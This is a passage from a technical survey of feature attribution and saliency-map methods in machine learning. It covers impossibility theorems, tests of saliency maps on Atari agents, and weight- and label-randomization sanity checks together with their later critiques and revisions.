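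They then tested the features that SHAP and LIME ranked highest (LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the input). On data about incomes and loans, they searched for small changes that would reverse a decision. The top features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. For two of the three data sets, the search found more reversals when it could change any feature except the top three than when it could change only one of those three. This comparison somewhat favours the remaining features in data sets that have more of them, but it shows that a high rank is a poor guide to what would change a decision. For a hospital admission model with over 200 features, SHAP ranked demographic features first, LIME the patient's main complaint, and a method based on reversals the triage information.

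A relevance of zero can also mislead, because the model may still use the feature. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when x1 − x2 is greater than 1, and ignores x3. At the input (1, 1, 1), setting any combination of features to a baseline of zero leaves the output unchanged, because x1 − x2 never exceeds 1. Standard methods can therefore give zero relevance both to x1, which the model uses, and to x3, which it doesn't. The paper's method looks for a neighbourhood of the input where changing a feature is most likely to be both necessary and sufficient for a change in the prediction. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) also treats changes as a separate question from ordinary attribution. The user chooses an alternative input, and the method divides the difference between the two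 outputs among the features.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many methods and questions, even a clever reader has no guarantee of extracting something useful from a map. They consider how a model's output depends on one feature within a distance δ of its current value, while the other features stay fixed. Two practical tasks need this information. In recourse, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature. In detecting spurious features, an auditor wants to know whether the output depends on something it should ignore, such as the watermark.

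The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity here requires only that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's relevance depends on its own function alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees the map and either rejects the null hypothesis or doesn't, possibly with the help of a coin. Two numbers measure how good the user's procedure is:

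- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the procedure does worst.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true, again for the worst model.

A perfect procedure scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the map and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, and someone who always rejects scores 0 and 1. The theorem states that

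specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every procedure that uses only the map. The two numbers can never add up to more than 1, which guessing already achieves.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with a suitable piecewise linear continuation elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

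Three tiny networks with one input show why the theorem holds. With a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2, consider

- f = ½·ReLU(x), which is rising at x = 2;
- f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which is flat there;
- f = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1), which is falling there.

Each network outputs 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a relevance of 1 in all three cases. Linearity extends the example to any number of features, because a network can add functions of other features without affecting the relevance of x. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any local behaviour and any relevance value, some model in the class has both. A feature can therefore have positive relevance even if raising it doesn't raise the output, or zero relevance even if it affects the output.

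In a medical example of the second inference, researchers analyzing clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. The theorem shows that this conclusion needs support from something besides the values, but not that it was false.

#### How often the inference fails

A worst case can be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They studied one-feature models of the form f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where n is a fixed power of at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For an input of 1 and suitable baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution differs from that of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

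They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tables and three image collections. For 20 test examples per data set, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. From these outputs, they determined whether raising or lowering the feature gave a higher score on average, and whether the score was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results little better than guessing in almost all experiments. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was close to guessing.

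The image results are probably the least relevant to ordinary use. They concern slight changes to ten individual pixels per example, which barely affect a classifier. The program also approximated SHAP by blocking out whole groups of pixels. An auditor asking about an entire watermark is interested in a larger effect, which a map might track better.

*Feature salience* (2026) tested attribution methods on networks trained with images in which a watermark was correlated with the label, images in which it wasn't, or images without watermarks. Every method gave the watermark about twice the relative importance expected, with no notable difference between the three kinds of training. A bright watermark on the map was therefore no evidence that training had taught the network a shortcut. The maps weren't necessarily wrong about the networks, though, because a network that has never seen a watermark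 may still react to one.

#### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem depends on which models the user has to consider. If the user knows the model is linear, all the common methods recover its behaviour exactly. Knowledge about the data or the training could also rule out enough models to make a map informative, although the experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't reliably rule out enough of them.

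It also concerns local questions. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient succeeds at exactly the sensitivity task on which complete and linear methods can fail. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, nor to LRP rules that lack completeness or linearity. And the three tiny networks do have something in common: in each of them, resetting x to the baseline lowers the output by 1, exactly as the relevance indicates. The map answered a question about removing the feature, but the user had asked about adjusting it. (With several interacting features, even this agreement can fail, as AND and OR show.)

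Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the task precisely and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters nearby, a program can try n random values and report a dependence if the output changes. This procedure never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest output change worth detecting, δ is how far the feature may move, and L is an upper limit on the model's slope. If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%.

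The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that guaranteeing a sensitivity above 90% for every small alteration of a ten-pixel watermark takes roughly 20,000 runs. Someone who only wants to know what happens when a particular grey patch replaces the watermark needs one run.

### Attributions as causal statements about the model

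Janzing and colleagues give a reason to think that some attributions already answer a causal question. They distinguish a feature of a real object from the number that a program feeds into the model. The two normally match, but nothing forces them to. A bank could enter an income of $50,000 for an applicant who earns $30,000, and the applicant's real savings and rent would stay the same. An intervention on one input therefore leaves the others as they were:

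E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Here Y is the model's output, "do" marks an intervention as opposed to an observation, and the remaining inputs follow their usual joint distribution. The right-hand side is the payoff that interventional Shapley values divide. The equation can be used without knowing how income, savings and rent affect one another in the world, because it requires only that the model's inputs cause its output, which is true of any program.

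This is a good reply, and it shows that the conclusion of the four-premise argument is too strong. Every payoff in a Shapley calculation is the result of an intervention on the model, or an average of such results, and the Shapley value averages the differences between payoffs. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. They are right about causes in the world, but a claim about what the model does with altered inputs doesn't need those assumptions.

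Shapley values still average an input's contribution over the orders in which inputs can be added. In the two-input network, the Shapley value of 0 for x1 is the average of −1 and +1. In the AND network, x1 contributes 0 if added first and 1 if added second. In the OR network, it contributes 1 if added first and 0 if added second, so its average is 1/2 in both networks. These averages are correct causal statements about the models, but a user who wants to know the effect of deleting x1 from the actual input needs the contribution when x1 is added last, which the average does not show.

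A recent comparison supports this narrower reading of attributions. *FlyHack* (2026) studied models of a visual system whose wiring follows a connectome, a map of the connections between real neurons. It attributed behaviours to individual connections and compared the results with interventions on every connection. The methods ranked important connections highly whatever replacement value they assumed, but the sizes of the attributed effects were meaningful only for the intervention the attribution was built to match, such as setting a connection to zero or to its average. Even with the matched versions of integrated gradients, 127 connections that belonged in the top 20 ranked outside the top 40, and 44% of these were inhibitory.

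Interventional values don't make correlated features easy to rank either. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns cases where no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two correlated features had equal effects, their order flipped about half the time with both ordinary and interventional SHAP, which alone would be harmless because a tie has no correct order. But when the effects differed by 0.10, the order still flipped 48% of the time with ordinary SHAP and 34% with interventional SHAP. The interventional figure comes from one software package that only approximates the theoretical value.

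Relevance scores can also mislead when they ignore how real-world features affect one another. Suppose a model receives rainfall and soil moisture as inputs for predicting a harvest but uses only the moisture. Janzing and colleagues' approach correctly gives rainfall zero relevance to the model, but this is misleading for a farmer, since rain makes the soil moist. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) argues that the approach captures only direct effects and misses root causes that act through other features. It proposes including the causal relations among real-world features in the calculation. The user must then know those relations from another source, because a network trained to predict harvests doesn't contain them.

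### Dividing as a question of its own

Decomposition can also be defended without any claim about interventions. Montavon and colleagues regard "what makes this image a car?" as a basic question in its own right. Decomposition addresses it by dividing the score into shares, which a user can show in a pie chart or add up over groups of pixels. For instance, a user can measure the background's share by comparing the total relevance inside a box around an object with the total outside it.

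Dividing an effect among its causes makes sense in some cases. Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question has an answer in classical physics because one law gives the gravitational force, another gives the electrical force, and the two forces add. The contributions of the inputs to a linear model also add, so each input's share equals the effect of deleting it.

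The question is much less clear when causes work only together. A child needs genes, food and schooling to get any exam marks, so it is hard to say what percentage of one child's marks comes from each. Biologists usually ask instead how far genetic differences account for differences across a population. The AND network has the same structure as the child's marks. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) examines the more general claim, made by several philosophers, that one thing can contribute more to an effect than another.

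Dividing a classifier's score among its inputs is like dividing an office's rent among its departments. The shares add up to the rent, follow a rule, and can be useful for comparing departments from year to year, but closing a department may not save its share. Relevance maps can be legitimate in the same sense when the user states the rule and the reference. However, Montavon and colleagues describe the comparison between the object and the background as quantifying how much a model relies on each. Reliance suggests a prediction about what would happen without the background, and the shares don't establish that prediction for a nonlinear network.

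### Testing claims about game-playing agents

Research on game-playing agents provides some evidence of how often people make this shift. These agents are neural networks trained with rewards to choose moves from the pixels on a screen. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims using saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also proposed an explanation of its behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some explanations seemed impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

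Many of these maps already come from interventions. One common method blurs part of the screen and measures the change in the output. Atrey and colleagues point out that blurring produces images the game could never show. It also changes pixels, but the claims are about things like balls, enemies and tunnels. They therefore used versions of two Atari games that let them change the game's state and draw a normal screen from it. They trained one agent per game and computed maps using gradients, blurring and the masking of whole objects.

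The first game was Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A well-known story is that agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it, and the map showed high saliency around the tunnel. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways. Instead, it weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the pattern, so the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location. This counts against using the map as evidence for the story but doesn't quite refute it, because the experiment measured saliency, not where the agent aimed.

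The second game, Amidar, resembles Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: periodically resetting it to zero, showing random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. The agent did worse by varying amounts, often because it died early, yet the saliency of the score changed little from its usual pattern. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged only from 0.04 to 0.27.

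The map correctly highlighted an input that few people would have suspected, and altering that input did affect the agent's play. But the map could not show how the agent used the score or how much a given alteration would matter. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend saliency maps for finding hypotheses, which researchers should state precisely enough to test by experiment.

In their last test, Atrey and colleagues checked whether enemies in Amidar became more salient as they approached the player, a pattern the researchers had noticed by eye. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was weak for all five enemies, between −0.30 and 0.12. The researchers describe this as no correlation, which is slightly too strong, since one enemy's correlation of −0.275 was far beyond what chance would produce. When they moved that enemy closer or farther away, the correlation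 shrank to −0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

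## Testing whether a map depends on the network's weights

An easier check than changing the network's input, as Atrey and colleagues did, is to keep the same picture and replace the network's weights and offsets with random numbers. The weights and offsets contain everything the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change when they are replaced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on several popular attribution methods and found that some of the maps hardly changed. Researchers still use the test and still disagree about what a good or bad result proves.

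### Four methods that clean up the gradient

Adebayo and colleagues tested the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, along with four methods that alter or average the gradient to produce a cleaner map.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input N times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

R(x) = (1/N) · Σₙ E(x + gₙ), with each gₙ drawn from a normal distribution

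Here E is the map being smoothed, usually the gradient. In the two-input network, the gradient at (1, 2) is (−1, 3). Adding noise with standard deviation 0.5 to each input switches off the second hidden neuron in about 26% of the copies, and the gradient for those copies is (2, 2). The average over all copies is therefore roughly (−0.2, 2.7).

Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at inactive ReLUs. Guided backpropagation also blocks it at any ReLU where the incoming gradient is negative. In the two-input network, the gradients arriving at h1 and h2 are 2 and −1. The method drops the −1 and sends the 2 back through h1's weights, which gives (2, 2). Much of the method's appeal comes from how sharp and tidy its maps look on photographs.

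Grad-CAM uses the last convolution layer, whose output is a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the picture a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one weight per grid, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aₖ(i, j), map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th grid and Z is the number of positions in it. The result is a coarse heatmap that the program stretches over the picture. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

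### Randomizing the weights

Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights of trained networks in two ways. In cascading randomization, they started with the layer nearest the output and worked back toward the input until the whole network was random. In independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others as trained. Each time, they compared the new map with the one from the trained network.

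The two-input network shows what can happen when only the top layer changes. The hidden neurons still output 3 and 1 at (1, 2), but the formula that combines them is different:

| Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·h1 − h2 (original) | (−1, 3) | (−1, 6) | (2, 2) |
| h1 − 2·h2 | (−5, 3) | (−5, 6) | (1, 1) |
| −h1 + 2·h2 | (5, −3) | (5, −6) | (6, −2) |

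With the second formula, the guided map is (1, 1), which looks the same as (2, 2) after rescaling for display, even though the gradient has changed a lot. With the third formula, the guided map changes too, so redrawing the weights once isn't enough to show whether a method depends on them.

The gradient times input column is complicated in a different way, because both relevances change sign between the first and last rows. If the signs are ignored, x2 ranks above x1 in both rows, but the order reverses if they are kept.

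The largest network Adebayo and colleagues tested was Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, whose weights they randomized in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one with hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 neurons. They trained both smaller networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On digits, the convolutional network was 99.2% accurate and the fully connected one 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution and found the same results with a uniform distribution.

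They judged the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity:

- Spearman's rank correlation, which is about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated, computed with the signs.
- The same correlation computed on absolute values.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of two maps in small windows and is 1 for identical maps.
- A correlation between histograms of gradients, which describe the direction of the edges in each map.

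They used the last two only on photographs. They compared random noise with the maps of 50 photographs to see what a low value looks like. The average for every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same in every network, no matter how many layers were random.

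Adebayo and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. When they replaced all its weights with random ones, its guided backpropagation map remained virtually indistinguishable from the original. A radiologist could have found the new map convincing, even though the network retained nothing from its training.

Whether gradient times input and integrated gradients passed the test depended on the similarity measure. In their maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, the edge histograms and the unsigned rank correlation all showed that these maps still resembled the originals, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

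Grad-CAM raises the same difficulty, though the paper doesn't discuss it. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM after randomization was about as high as that of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so by SSIM alone it would have been counted among the methods that failed.

Part of the result for guided backpropagation also came from a programming error. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) repeated the experiment and obtained different guided maps. It confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when early layers were randomized. The claim that these maps never change is therefore wrong for the early layers.

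The bug doesn't account for the whole failure. Sixt and colleagues ran the cascading test with their own setup on 200 images, using the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The guided map still stayed the same when they randomized the last layer of VGG-16. Several methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even when some convolution layers were random too. Besides guided backpropagation, these included LRP's z+ rule, deep Taylor decomposition and other methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward rule. DeepLIFT was the only method of this type that passed. (The failures have an algebraic cause, which lies in how such rules combine from layer to layer.)

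For some methods, randomizing the weights mainly flipped the sign of the entire map. Sixt and colleagues therefore also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher similarity. Without this step, a method whose map had only changed sign would have seemed to depend on the weights.

### Why maps of random networks look plausible

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. People usually expect the evidence for an object to lie along its edges, so a viewer can easily mistake an outline of the object for an explanation of the network's classification.

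An untrained network can mark edges because of its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues worked this out for a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter at every position of a grey picture, passes each result through a ReLU and adds everything up. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂f/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ a(i + k, j + m) · w(k, m), with k and m running over −1, 0 and 1

where w holds the filter's weights and a is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. In a uniform area, the neurons around each pixel are all in the same state, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge, some neurons are on and others off, so the gradient there differs from its surroundings. This happens even with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that something similar occurs in deep networks. In another test, they erased everything from a picture except its edges,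 and the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much as before.

Maps that multiply by the input keep the picture because the input's structure carries over into the product. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied one image pixel by pixel by two unrelated sets of random numbers, to imitate gradients that contain no information. The structure of the image dominated both products. When the background of a digit is coded as zero, all the relevance must fall on the strokes, whatever the network. People recognise the digit and overlook that the positive and negative signs within it have been scrambled.

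In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ by computing integrated gradients with and without it. In an Inception network with randomized layers, dropping the factor cut the SSIM with the original map almost in half. Randomizing only the last layer was enough to bring the rank correlation near zero, with or without the factor.

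Kokhlikyan and colleagues then repeated the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify short texts as positive or negative. Both versions changed as soon as they randomized the weights. Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and the program adds up the relevances of these numbers to get one value per word. They point out that positive and negative relevances tend to cancel in this sum, and that the list has no visible shape that could survive randomization. Integrated gradients had seemed unresponsive to the weights mostly because people were applying them to images.

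### Training on shuffled labels

A second test in the 2018 paper randomizes the labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the digits and the clothing pictures, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. They trained networks until they reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled training labels. Such a network can only memorize the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new pictures. For each test image, they compared the map from this network with the map from a network trained on the true labels.

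Their medical example shows the purpose most clearly. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations couldn't have been about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into less connected regions. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten 0. In the integrated gradients and gradient times input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit stayed easy to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake these maps for those of a properly trained network.

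This test is hard to interpret. A network that memorises digits still has to tell them apart by their strokes, since the rest of the image is mostly blank, so a correct map of its decision could well concentrate on the strokes too. The way the network uses the strokes should change, but an overlay in which the whole digit lights up doesn't show that clearly.

### What a failure proves

The tests are useful because every attribution method has invariances, meaning changes to the network or the data that leave its maps the same. If a task depends on something that such a change destroys, the method can't help with the task. For example, someone looking for a fault in a trained network needs information about its weights, which a map that would look the same with random weights doesn't provide.

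Passing the test proves much less than failing it. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the resulting noise as a "relevance map". Any change to the weights would give a completely different picture, so the program would pass even though its maps explain nothing. Adebayo and colleagues accordingly call their tests sanity checks. They present them as checks to run before using a method, and describe the paper as a step toward stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

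A method fails the test when its maps for the two networks look similar. This can happen because the method ignores the weights, but also because the correct maps for both networks happen to be similar, or because the similarity measure does not capture what changed. Most of the later criticism concerns the last two explanations.

### When the task hides the difference

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) consider a picture of a single digit. The map for a network trained to read digits should highlight the digit. A network with random weights may also respond mainly to the digit, because the picture contains nothing else. If the two maps agree, the cause may be the picture rather than the saliency method. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem because many show one centred object.

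They set this out as a causal graph with four variables. T is the task, meaning a distribution of images and labels. X is the image, M is the choice between a trained and a random network, and S is the map. Arrows run from T to M, because the task determines what the trained network learned, and from T to X, because the images come from the task. Arrows also run from X and M to S. Besides the direct arrow from M to S, the two are connected by a back-door path, M ← T → X → S. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the task confounds the comparison, and that a fair test must take it into account:

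Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Mₜ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The formula averages the difference between their maps over all the tasks the image could have come from.

The 2018 test uses the same image for both networks, and holding X fixed already blocks the back-door path, so "confounding" isn't quite the right word. The formula still shows that training can change a map more on some tasks than on others, so a method that looks unresponsive on one task may respond on another.

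Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one wouldn't single out. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of each handwritten digit with probability 1/2 and trained a network to tell damaged digits from intact ones. An intact digit could come from this task or from ordinary digit reading. If both tasks are equally common, the formula gives the half-digit task a weight of 1/3 and ordinary digit reading a weight of 2/3. The guided backpropagation map for ordinary digit reading is nearly the same as for a random network, but the map for the half-digit task is clearly different, so the average isn't zero and guided backpropagation passes.

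In another task, the pictures showed a digit, either alone or with a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, the first network's guided map highlighted the digit and the second's highlighted the shape.

The most realistic task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon. Each pair contained one image from a group of five classes (acorn, espresso, banana, ice cream, gondola) and one from another group (wok, cauliflower, space heater, payphone, baboon), in random positions. The correct label was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld took a ResNet18 already trained on photographs and trained it further on the pairs, to about 77% accuracy. In their examples, this network's maps had positive relevance only on the espresso. Maps from a network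 with random weights, and from the ResNet18 before the extra training, had positive relevance on both photographs. This held for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model by providing a clear counterexample. They are less useful for explaining an ordinary ImageNet classifier, where the guided map may still look the same whatever the upper layers contain. The experiments also don't separate the effects of different layers. Training on a new task can change the lower layers as well as the upper ones, so a method that responds only to the lower layers could pass. The result is therefore compatible with what Sixt and colleagues found when they randomized from the top. Yona and Greenfeld also rely on looking at example maps, the kind of evidence the 2018 paper warned about, although they knew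 in advance where the relevance should be.

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, interprets a failed test in the same way. A failure shows that for some combinations of method and task, the network's structure alone is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation, but not that the method ignores the weights in general.

### Noise gets the best score

Guided backpropagation and several LRP rules do poorly on tests that randomize the network's weights. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) tested methods differently, by covering the parts of a picture marked as most relevant and measuring the effect on the network's score. Guided backpropagation and those LRP rules did clearly better than gradient-based methods on this test. The researchers looked to the randomization test to explain the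 conflicting results. Several of them had helped develop LRP and so had a stake in the answer, but their main points are mathematical and anyone can check them.

One concerns the measure of similarity. For two maps A and B, SSIM in a small window is

SSIM = (2·μA·μB + C1)/(μA² + μB² + C1) · (2·σAB + C2)/(σA² + σB² + C2)

where μ is a mean, σ² a variance and σAB the covariance of the two maps, and C1 and C2 are small constants. A low SSIM counts as a good result, because it suggests that randomizing the network changed the map. Binder and colleagues proved that if the means and variances are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero. It is then at most C2/(σA² + σB² + C2). For maps with a variance of 0.04 and the usual constant of 0.0009, that is about 0.01. Pure noise has zero covariance with any other map, so it achieves the best possible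 score without explaining anything.

They proved similar results for Spearman's rank correlation and for the average squared difference between two maps, so changing the measure doesn't solve the problem. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, and the test can't separate the effect of this noisiness on a gradient map's good score from the effect of real dependence on the weights.

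This makes the test unsuitable for ranking methods, but the gradient clearly still depends on the weights.

### How much a faithful map should change

The other objection is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of a network's behaviour unchanged. The network is a composition f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower part, which keeps its trained weights, and g is the upper part, which the test randomizes. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does f, whatever g is, so a faithful map should give that pixel no relevance before or after randomization.

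Binder and colleagues illustrate this with VGG-16. They randomized the weights above layer 12 five times and computed LRP maps. A golf ball, the hole, the outline of a fish and the features of a face stood out before and after randomization, while grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant. The grass and lake surface were already unimportant when the researchers explained layer 12's activations directly.

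Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose every neuron in a strong group is at least K times as active as every neuron in a weak group, and a program draws the weights above them from a normal distribution with mean zero. Binder and colleagues worked out how likely the weak group is to contribute as much to the next neuron as the strong group does, given that the strong group's contribution is positive. The probability is at most

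½ − (1/π) · arctan(K / √(|weak| / |strong|))

where the bars stand for the number of neurons in each group. In the two-input network at (1, 2), h1 outputs 3 and h2 outputs 1, so K is 3 and the probability is about 10%. Even with random weights on top, h1 usually dominates, and a map that follows its influence will keep giving relevance to the inputs that activate it.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, can also keep a map stable when weights are randomized. ResNets rely on these connections. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer in a ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores, because much of the signal had bypassed the layer. The relevance that went through the randomized weights changed, but the LRP map barely did, because most of the relevance came through the skip connection.

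Discarding signs makes a map look even more stable than it should. Randomizing the top layers can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it while the strongest activations stay in the same places. Absolute values hide this reversal. If a map changes from (−1, 6) to (5, −6), its absolute values change from (1, 6) to (5, 6), and the second entry appears unchanged. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly showing that integrated gradients pass the cascading test if the signs are kept. The original 2018 paper had also reported signed results, but some of its visual comparisons and measurements used absolute values.

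A smaller problem was how Adebayo and colleagues rescaled the maps. They scaled each map to the range from −1 to 1, so a single extreme pixel could set the scale for all the others. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the square root of the average squared relevance, which is much less sensitive to extreme pixels.

These arguments explain why a faithful map might keep some resemblance to the original, but not why it should remain virtually identical. In a later experiment on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, randomizing the top layer was enough to reduce accuracy on 1,000 classes to about 0.1%, which is chance. The score for "boat" may still depend on the same pixels after that, but there is no reason for it to depend on them in the same way. Nobody has worked out how much similarity a perfectly faithful map should retain. Binder and colleagues suggest comparing only the pixels the network responds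 to and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections, but they admit that such corrections are hard to define and would differ between architectures.

They accept that a change in the weights should affect the explanation, but recommend using the test only to check whether it does. Among methods that pass, a lower similarity between the maps from before and after the change doesn't mean a better map.

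### Repairing the test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two new versions of the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2024) describes them in full and evaluates them on photographs and on images of digits and clothing.

The smooth version reduces noise by averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the input, for both the original and the randomized network, before comparing the two averages. Fifty copies were enough for stable results. The gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, because less of their score came from noise, while the z+ rule and guided backpropagation scored about the same. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

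That reduction is small, so if averaging removed most of the noise, noise explained only a minor part of the gap between the methods. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input is also what SmoothGrad does, so the smooth version of the test no longer evaluates the plain gradient.

The efficient version avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's relevances into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, ξ = −Σ pᵢ·log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar relevances and high if the relevances are spread evenly over the bins. The score is the relative increase after the whole network has been randomized:

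(ξ(random) − ξ(original)) / ξ(original)

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so its map should be less informative too. The method needs only two maps per image and doesn't require choosing which layers to randomize first.

But it no longer measures quite the same thing, because a histogram ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved every relevance value to a different pixel, the map would change completely but the score would still be zero. A positive score means that the map became more disorderly in a particular sense, which is at best indirect evidence that it depends on what the network learned.

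The efficient version also ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. It usually ranked purely random maps lower than the original test did, as it should, but in some settings it ranked Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the epsilon rule slightly below them. No method was best on every network and data set.

Hedström and colleagues tested the order of randomization separately. When they started with the layer nearest the input, the similarity fell faster for all methods. Guided backpropagation and the z+ rule had seemed almost independent of the weights, but their maps now changed. This fits the correction by Sixt and colleagues, since the old bug had hidden the changes in the lower layers. Accuracy dropped equally fast in both orders, so the difference came from which weights the maps depend on.

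To find out whether the repairs helped, they scored each version of the test for reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances of the input or the network, and different results after severe ones. They compared the three versions across 16 combinations of network, data and attribution methods. The efficient version scored highest in nine, the smooth version in seven and the original in none, but the margins were often small. On VGG-16 with one set of methods, the scores were 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. The highest score in any combination was 0.740. A test can also be reliable in this sense and still measure the wrong thing.

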